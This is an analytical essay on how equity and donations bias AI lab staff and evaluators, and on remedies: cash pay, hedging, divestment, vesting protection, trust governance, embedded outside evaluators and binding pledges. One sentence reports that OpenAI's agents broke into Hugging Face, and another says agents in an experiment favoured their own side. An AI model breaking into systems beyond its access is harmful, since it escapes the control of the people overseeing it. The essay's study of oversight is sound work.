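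The comparison is closer for the company's leaders, whose decisions affect everyone's donations at once. A 30 percent fall in the share price would cut the $248 billion total by about $74 billion. At $5,000 for each life saved, that money would save about 15 million lives, nearly twice the number that the model would kill on average. A founder could therefore conclude that releasing the model was the humane choice.

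This reasoning has several flaws. Charities would run out of lives to save at $5,000 each long before they had spent $74 billion. The share price might recover, and extinction would prevent every future generation from existing. But people who have spent years working out how to do the most good with money are used to such calculations, and few of their colleagues would have a financial reason to look for the mistakes.

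Unnoticed bias is probably the bigger problem here too, and a pledge may do little to reduce it. An employee who approves a risky model to pay for a second house might feel ashamed and reconsider, while one who does it to fund malaria nets can feel that they have made a hard but responsible choice. No known study has compared the safety judgements of employees who have and haven't pledged shares.

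### What the money could do

The case for donation pledges rests much more on the money they would give to charity than on any effect on bias. By TechCrunch's count, $248 billion is about 40 percent of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to Pollard.

Even a small part of this money would greatly increase funding for AI safety research outside the labs. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). One percent of $248 billion would pay for nearly 70 grants of that size. If employees had refused the shares, the gain would have gone to Anthropic's other shareholders. Carlsmith guessed that many people who share the values of effective altruism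 should be glad that various Anthropic employees accepted equity despite the conflict, though he said this depends on how much the employees donate and to what.

Very little of the money from shares has visibly reached charities so far. Anthropic has promised gifts as a company, including $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. That money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar causes. The company has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a scheme that places people early in their careers at nonprofits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children.

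None of this is AI safety research. Employees may have done more than is publicly known. The employee who helped colleagues with their plans wrote that some "very substantial" arrangements were still largely confidential.

Charities are already spending in anticipation of new donations. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health work, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to go to such causes. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has stockpiled mobile phones so it can reach more of them.

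Employees may not give away all that they promise. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects people made rich by AI to feel more urgency. Employees are busy, and giving away millions of dollars well takes time. Those who use donor-advised funds can put off choosing which charities get the money for years.

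Delaying donations is an odd choice for people who think AI could kill everyone within a decade. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's equity complained that being a rich philanthropist is pointless if the world ends before you give the money away. A donor who keeps the shares while waiting is also betting that Anthropic will keep growing, and has a reason to hope that nothing slows it down.

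### A safety field that depends on lab shares

If safety research gets a large part of this money, many of the people who scrutinise Anthropic will owe their jobs to Anthropic's success. Some already have such ties. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removes their private gain, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away depends on their price.

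Redwood helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood's main funders had invested in Anthropic, whose biggest rival is OpenAI. One of those funders, Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook, and there is no sign that the investment affected Redwood's work. But OpenAI's defenders could cite it as a reason to suspect bias if they dislike the findings.

Political opponents have noticed the ties between AI labs and the groups that scrutinise them. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, made a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that want labs to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He wrote that many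 of the twelve had grown with money from effective altruism and that the same names recur on their boards. The chief executive of one had worked for both OpenAI and a philanthropic funder. Some overlap is inevitable in such a small field, and it doesn't show that any evaluation was wrong.

The direct effect of the share price on such organisations is easy to exaggerate. Suppose an evaluator gets 40 percent of its budget from people who give away Anthropic shares. If one of its reports cut the share price by 30 percent and donations fell by as much, the evaluator would lose 12 percent of its budget. Few reports would move the price that far. If the donors took offence and stopped giving, it would lose the full 40 percent, so offending them is the greater financial risk.

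Donors could also affect the field without threatening anyone. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that Anthropic employees share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest, so their separate gifts will tend to favour similar projects. Research that helps labs build AI more safely might then grow much faster than campaigns to stop them from building it. The essay also gives the counterargument that thousands of employees hold many different views, and some may well fund the company's critics. Government money for safety research is growing too, which would dilute the donors' influence. Hardly any employees can donate most of their shares yet, so it is too early to tell whether their gifts will have this effect.

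### Have the recipients adopted rules?

METR has one of the few published rules aimed at this problem. Its founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The rule excludes the donors who would have the most to gain from a friendly evaluation. But half is a high limit, because an organisation that lost 45 percent of its income would have to dismiss staff or find new donors quickly, and so would have good reason not to upset the donors who provide that share. It is also unclear how METR would treat a founder's money that arrived through a grantmaker or a donor-advised fund.

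Funders' conflict-of-interest policies deal with the personal interests of their staff, and do much less about a conflict that comes from the source of the money. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers disclosure, gifts and personal investments, and acknowledges that many team members have close ties to groups that benefit from its grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Before joining Anthropic, he wrote that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing this.

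Other recipients may have no published rule. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter essay, says that SaferAI, which rates the labs' safety practices, has none. The essay identifies SaferAI's main funder as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. The essay concedes that SaferAI has downgraded labs three times, which suggests that the group doesn't simply favour them.

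### Donating or forfeiting?

An employee who forfeits all their equity has no financial interest left in the share price, and outsiders can understand that immediately. To judge a donation pledge, outsiders would need to know whether it is binding, how much equity the employee kept, and whether the charity has sold its shares. A pledge is also weaker evidence that the employee is worried about safety. The employee in the example gives up $2 million and sees $8 million go to causes they chose, and a committed altruist would gladly accept that trade even with no worries about safety.

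But if the same employee forfeited all $4 million to remove the bias, charity would lose the $8 million it could have had. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on the employee's job. Before the charity sells, a 30 percent fall in the share price would cost the employee and the charity $3 million between them. For an engineer whose objection raises the chance of that fall by one in a thousand, the expected loss is $3,000. Giving up charity's $8 million to remove such a small incentive would be a waste. A risk evaluator whose objection decides whether the price falls has the whole $3 million at stake, four fifths of it charity's money.

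## How could the conflict be reduced?

Only a few people at a lab can stop a release, so a lab could deal with much of the conflict by changing how it pays perhaps a hundred people instead of 5,000. The change should remove a real bias at a cost the lab can bear, and the people who must approve it need a reason to agree. It also has to keep working when a delay would be expensive, because that is when people will try to get round it.

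### Paying evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, the reader who later pressed Carlsmith about his equity, made the simplest proposal in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (September 2024). He complained that nearly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm at an AI company "risks personally losing huge sums of money" by doing so, and proposed that labs pay these people in cash instead. He suspects that making AI safe is hard, but he thinks survival may depend on getting basics like this right even if it is easy.

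One person who discussed the proposal estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large lab earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year for 1,000 people, but only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and for 100 evaluators it would cost $60 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the listing. Pay has probably risen since 2024, but the company could afford ten times as much.

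If a lab pays its evaluators in cash instead of shares, recruitment is a bigger problem than cost. Suppose the share price quadruples soon after two people join. An employee granted $2 million in shares could end up with $8 million, while an evaluator promised $2 million in cash would still get $2 million. The lab can't promise to make up the difference later, because the evaluator would then gain from a higher share price, but it can pay more from the start. A 50 percent premium for 100 evaluators would add $30 million a year. Some candidates would still turn the job down because they expect the shares to rise sharply, but a lab may not want the applicants who are most optimistic about its shares to evaluate its models.

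Carlsmith worried about safety staff feeling pressure to refuse their equity while labs change nothing. Refusing would mean a very large pay cut, about two thirds on the figures above, and strong researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to make AI more capable instead. This is a good reason not to rely on personal sacrifice, but it doesn't count against Scholl's proposal if evaluators receive at least the same total in cash.

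Paying risk evaluators in cash would not remove the conflict for evaluators who already own shares, or for the leaders who can overrule them. A lab would also have to define who counts as a risk evaluator, and it could give the title to junior staff while senior researchers with shares made the decisions. If Greenblatt is right that colleagues respect a warning more when it costs the evaluator money, they would take some warnings from cash-paid evaluators less seriously. A lab's management could adopt the proposal without asking a regulator, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have done so.

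### Hedging

Evaluators who have to accept shares could try to offset them with an investment that gains value when the shares fall. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, looked into this in 2023, shortly before joining Google DeepMind. In *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?*, an online dialogue named after his alias, he said his first instinct had been to decline the equity, but then he realised how much of his pay it made up.

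One method he considered was a collar, in which an employee buys a put and sells a call. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so buying one limits the employee's losses if the share price falls. Puts are expensive; in an example from Fidelity's *Guide to collars*, a put on a fund that tracks the American stock market costs 1.75 percent of the fund's price for 46 days of protection. To help pay for the put, the employee sells someone else a call, which gives that person the right to buy the share at a higher fixed price until a set date. The employee therefore gives up any gain above that price.

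Barchart's *With Google Stock at $3 Trillion, Here's How to Embrace the Rally* describes a collar on Google's shares when they traded at about $250. It had a floor of $235 and a cap of $300, cost about 2 percent, and expired in January 2026. If an evaluator with $5 million of Google shares had bought it and the price had fallen by 30 percent, they would have lost $400,000, including the cost of the collar, instead of $1.5 million. But it would not have softened a 5 percent fall, because the floor was 6 percent below the starting price. A collar like this would therefore not protect an evaluator against the smaller drop that a short delay to one model might cause.

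Turner wanted the put and the call to have the same fixed price. The employee then gets that price for the shares and no longer gains or loses when the market price changes. This works well for shares an employee already owns, but Turner would receive most of his monthly over four years, and he didn't know how long he would stay. If he had hedged a $2 million grant on the first day and left after a year, he would have had no shares to cover $1.5 million of the hedge. If Google's share price had quadrupled by then, he would have owed $4.5 million.

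A private contract could avoid this. A buyer would agree to buy each batch of shares as it vested, at a price fixed in advance, and the contract would end if Turner left Google. The other participant in the dialogue thought Turner would find it very hard to get a buyer by giving up less than 2 percent of the shares' value, but would quite likely find one by giving up 10 percent, which is $200,000 on a $2 million grant. Turner was definitely willing to give up 2 percent.

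Then his employment contract arrived. It mentioned a company policy that prohibits "any Google employee hedging Google stock", and he concluded that this probably ruled out most of his ideas.

American law lets listed companies decide whether their staff may hedge, but requires them to disclose the policy when shareholders vote on directors. Anthropic will have to disclose its policy before its first such vote. Until the spring, the lock-up probably prevents most of its staff from hedging, since these agreements usually forbid hedging as well as selling.

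Hedging is harder still at a private company such as OpenAI. Its shares have no options market, hardly anyone could lend shares to someone who wanted to bet against them, and a private contract to hand shares over later would normally need the company's consent. An employee could bet against a listed company that owns part of OpenAI, such as Microsoft, but a safety finding that badly hurt OpenAI's share price might barely affect Microsoft's.

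Turner also considered asking Google for a fixed dollar amount of stock at each vesting date, which seems the most promising version. If an evaluator receives $500,000 of shares a year, priced on the day they vest, their unvested pay no longer depends on the share price. They can sell the shares as they arrive, and the lab doesn't have to spend cash on salaries. At a private lab, they would still have to wait for a tender offer to sell.

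His fallback, which needed nobody's permission, was to give charity any gain on his shares above their starting value. He pointed out that he would still want the charity to get the money. He would also still lose money if the price fell below that value.

An executive who works on safety at Google doubted that the effort was worthwhile, replying that they almost never think about the share price in their normal work. The exception was public speaking, because a blunder could lower the share price but no talk could be good enough to raise it. This is a fair point about Google, but it applies much less to Anthropic. The exception for public speaking is also important, because safety researchers may have to tell the public or Congress things that would hurt their employer.

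### Selling before taking a sensitive job

Turner thought he could wait, and pay for a more expensive solution if he ever became important enough to influence a release. The other participant answered that people might trust him with a "stop button" only if he had already given up his interest in the shares. Insider-trading law is another reason not to wait, because evaluators need to either sell their shares before they see a model's test results or set up automatic sales in advance.

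Two American laws deal with this problem in other jobs. Under Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X, an accounting firm is not independent of a company it audits if anyone on the audit team owns even one share in that company. The ban also covers everyone who supervises the team, up to the firm's chief executive, along with their spouses and dependants. Someone who inherits shares in a client has at most 30 days to sell them once they know about the shares and are free to sell.

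Labs could copy this rule almost word for word for outside evaluators. Inside a lab, it would also have to cover every manager who can overrule an evaluator. Amodei would have to sell about $20 billion of shares or let somebody else decide which models to release. It's hard to imagine a founder agreeing to that. American law doesn't stop even a company's internal auditors from owning its shares.

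The ban on shares also leaves other financial ties in place. Arthur Andersen could not own shares in Enron, but it earned about $52 million in fees from the company in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting.

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law, forbids federal officials to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter if they know it affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child or prospective employer. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the violation was wilful. Officials can comply by staying out of the matter, selling the asset or getting a written waiver, and regulations exempt small holdings of listed shares.

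A lab could put similar rules in its employment contracts and dismiss employees who broke them. But a government department can hand a decision to a colleague with no shares, and at most labs nearly everyone has some. If everyone with shares stood aside from a release decision, there might be nobody left who understood the model, so in practice the rule would require a lab's evaluators to sell their shares.

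Section 1043 of the tax code lets officials who have to sell assets defer tax on the gain until they sell the new investment. They need a certificate from the government's ethics office before the sale, and must put the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days. Henry Paulson used this provision when he became Treasury secretary in 2006 and sold nearly $500 million of shares in Goldman Sachs, the bank he had run.

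Private-sector employees don't qualify. An early Anthropic employee who paid almost nothing for $5 million of shares might owe $1.8 million in federal and California tax on selling them. They would probably owe a similar amount whenever they sold, so the cost of selling early is mainly what that $1.8 million could have earned in the meantime. At 5 percent, this is $90,000 a year, which a lab could easily reimburse. Someone whose stock units have just vested would owe very little additional tax on selling, because the units are taxed as pay when they vest.

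An evaluator who sells shares misses any later growth in their value. That loss is harder to reimburse, and some may refuse the job because of it. An evaluator who wants the money to go to charity can instead make an irrevocable gift of the shares to a fund that sells them at once. A blind trust, in which a manager handles the shares without telling the owner what they do, is much less useful. Evaluators know what they put into the trust, and will still care about the share price until they have reason to believe the manager has sold.

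According to one participant in an online discussion of OpenAI's exit papers, several jobs that former employees took elsewhere required them to give up or donate their lab equity. If outside employers can ask for this, labs can ask the same of the people who evaluate their models.

### Protecting unvested shares

Even employees who sell their vested shares may fear that the company will dismiss them and cancel their unvested shares. A lab could promise that if it dismisses someone who gave a safety warning in good faith, their shares will keep vesting as though they had stayed. That would remove the $900,000 expected loss from dismissal in the earlier example, though the employee could still lose their salary.

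Companies already know how to write such terms. In many takeovers, if the new owner dismisses an executive without good cause within about a year, the executive's unvested shares vest immediately. Protecting employees who give safety warnings would cost a lab little unless it often dismissed people for giving them. If five people a year won claims worth $4 million each, the lab would pay $20 million a year.

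It would be better to pay the claim in cash, at the average share price in the month before the warning. If the shares kept vesting instead, a former employee would lose money whenever their criticism lowered the price, and might stay quiet.

Good faith would be hard to judge. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could quickly file a safety report. The contract could require that the employee filed the report before any notice of dismissal and honestly believed it. A lab could also find another reason to dismiss a real critic. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had mishandled sensitive information, so it would presumably have refused to pay under a vesting promise. An outside arbitrator with access to the company's records would therefore have to decide such disputes.

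OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* already forbids retaliation, so the company has accepted the principle. But a promise about vesting belongs in each employee's contract, because a company can rewrite its policies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but an employee deciding whether to risk $4 million needs a promise that the company can't change in this way.

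### Bonuses for safety

Labs could also tie bonuses to safety. Suppose an evaluator gets a yearly bonus of $200,000, but loses it if a model they approved causes a serious accident. If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing one, approving it costs the evaluator $4,000 on average. In an earlier example, blocking a model cost an evaluator with $5 million of shares $250,000. The bonus would have to be $12.5 million to offset that, so it makes far more sense to remove the shares first.

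A bonus can also reward good statistics instead of safety. In April 2010 an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, killed 11 people. The following year Transocean told shareholders that, by its own measures, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, and it paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. The measures relied heavily on how often people had accidents, so the explosion had little effect on them. After an outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a memorial fund for the victims' families.

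Evaluators could game such a bonus more easily than drillers could, because evaluators help decide what counts as an incident. If a lab paid them for recording few incidents, they would have a reason to classify a failure as a minor bug. Paying them for each danger they found might instead lead them to report trivial ones.

People who discussed Scholl's proposal had more ambitious ideas. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until they could prove they had been right, and then give them a huge prize. Someone objected that only people with another income could afford to take that job. Nobody could collect the prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and neither scheme could reward an evaluator for preventing a catastrophe, since nobody would see the catastrophe happen.

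It is safer to reward work that others can check soon afterwards. For example, evaluators could predict how often a new model will break its rules in its first three months of use, and earn more if their predictions are close. This would at least give them the regular feedback they now lack. But the agents in the company-valuation experiment also earned money for accuracy, and they still favoured their own side.

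### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A lab could leave pay unchanged and give the final say to people who own no shares. Anthropic has gone furthest in doing this. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits. These shares let the trustees elect a number of directors that was to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By the time it filed to go public, Anthropic said these directors would make up a majority of the board.

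Anthropic's trustees own no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service, the company said when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, had joined them. Because they gain nothing if the company's value rises, they have less of a financial conflict than anyone on the staff.

Anthropic's trustees may not own shares, but they don't decide which models to release. They choose most of the directors, who oversee the managers who make those decisions. The early-release terms of Anthropic's lock-up cover directors other than the founders, which suggests that some directors own shares.

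The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The founders have their special voting share, and other employees are to receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain questions. So people with most of their wealth in the company can take authority back from the trustees, who have no money at stake. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it after that.

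Lack of expertise may matter as much as lack of power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees whose backgrounds included AI safety. There are now four: Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The company describes their combined experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Trustees who can't judge a technical dispute have to rely on people who can, and at Anthropic most of those people own shares. The trustees also choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

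To make the Trust a stronger check, the founders would have to give up their power to overrule it, at least on safety. They could also require that the directors the Trust elects own no shares, and that a majority of those directors approve each major release. None of this would cost the company much money.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter. The other nine don't necessarily own shares, but they have to serve both the charity's mission and the investors. The Foundation also owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring, so even directors with no shares know that the charity will have less to spend if the share price falls.

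### Outside evaluators

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

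The same announcement gives the clearest rule on equity that any lab has published. Evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they’re evaluating" or depend on it financially. The wording allows them to own shares in a rival, which could bias them the other way. The rule could also cause problems for evaluators recently hired from the lab they would evaluate. If Benton still has Anthropic shares under the lock-up, for example, he may not be able to sell them before the spring, so METR would have to keep him off evaluations of Anthropic until then.

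Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, bars anyone with a financial interest in a lab from evaluating it (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Apollo normally charges the lab a market price for its work but refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it won't take grants or investments from labs it evaluates. American audit rules similarly let clients pay their auditors but forbid fees that depend on the findings.

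A lab that pays its evaluator can stop paying. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture and that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, and is one of the firms whose engineers are training in a $100 million programme that Anthropic funds. The SEC's rules normally bar an auditor from having a significant business relationship with a client. Even an evaluator at Accenture who owns no Anthropic shares may know that a harsh report could annoy an important partner.

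OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. A cool-off period usually requires people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. American law similarly bars senior examiners who supervise a large bank from taking a job there for a year after they leave the regulator.

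Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Screening for equity is sensible, but the company under assessment shouldn't run it, because it could also use the screening to keep out its critics. Transluce can take disputes to the Foundation's safety committee, which will receive its full findings. The public version will leave out results about models that only OpenAI uses, and OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from it.

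Rules about lab shares don't cover every way an evaluator's owners could profit. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has its own shareholders. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, as relayed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A Goodfire employee with no OpenAI shares could still become rich if OpenAI made another offer. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders aren't looking for a quick sale, but an audit firm would at least have to disclose this sort of interest.

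Friendships are harder to regulate than shareholdings. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have to step aside. METR might struggle to meet that standard, since few people have the necessary skills and many of them know each other. If people favour their own side even without being paid to, as the experiments on bias suggest, these ties may weaken METR's independence more than a few shares would.

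The evaluators' access is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In return, the evaluators can describe what they weren't allowed to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a six-person team's four months of work at OpenAI, calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

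None of these evaluators can stop a release. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. For now, evaluators are better able to expose a biased decision than to take it away from the people with the bias. A law could change that by requiring evaluators' approval for a release and paying them from a fund to which every lab had to contribute.

### A pledge that would bind

Employees who own shares they are free to transfer can bind themselves without waiting for their lab or Congress to act. In the example below, an employee of a listed lab owns 20,000 vested shares worth $100 each.

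| Term | What the pledge provides |
|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 shares, worth $1 million on the day of transfer |
| Trigger | Before 1 July 2030, the lab sells access to a model that beats its previous best on most of the tests it publishes, and no outside evaluator has first published a report based on at least 30 days with that model |
| Judge of the trigger | A retired judge with no shares in any AI company, who decides within 60 days using only public information |
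| Holder | A trust company, under a trust that the employee can't revoke or amend; it sells the shares within ten days and buys Treasury bills |
| If the trigger occurs | The holder pays everything to a named global health charity |
| If it does not | The holder returns everything to the employee in July 2030 |

The employee completes the transfer on the day they sign, so the pledge doesn't depend on a promise alone, and the charity has a good reason to press its claim. The judge mostly has to compare dates and published test results, so the employee never needs to reveal a company secret. Because the holder sells the shares immediately, the $1 million no longer depends on the lab's share price.

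An evaluator who signed this pledge would lose $1 million if the lab skipped outside testing, so they would have a personal reason to insist on the testing. At the 10 percent odds used earlier, the pledge costs $100,000 on average, which is enough to deter someone from signing if they would gain only $50,000 by looking principled.

The pledge does not affect the other 10,000 shares, and the employee may owe tax on the half that the holder sells. The lab would have to allow the transfer but would not have to approve the terms.

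A lab could satisfy the trigger with a bland report from a friendly evaluator, so the pledge should name the evaluators whose reports count. The trigger also doesn't cover models that the lab uses only internally. Covering them would require the judge to rely on facts that the public can't see, unless an embedded evaluator could confirm them.

The choice of charity also needs care. If the employee would have given it money anyway, and values each dollar it receives at 80 cents, triggering the pledge costs them the equivalent of only $200,000. The average cost of signing is then $20,000, low enough for someone who only wants to look principled to sign. Naming a recipient the employee doesn't care about would fix this. The US Treasury, for example, accepts gifts towards the national debt, though it is less likely than a charity to try to collect the money.
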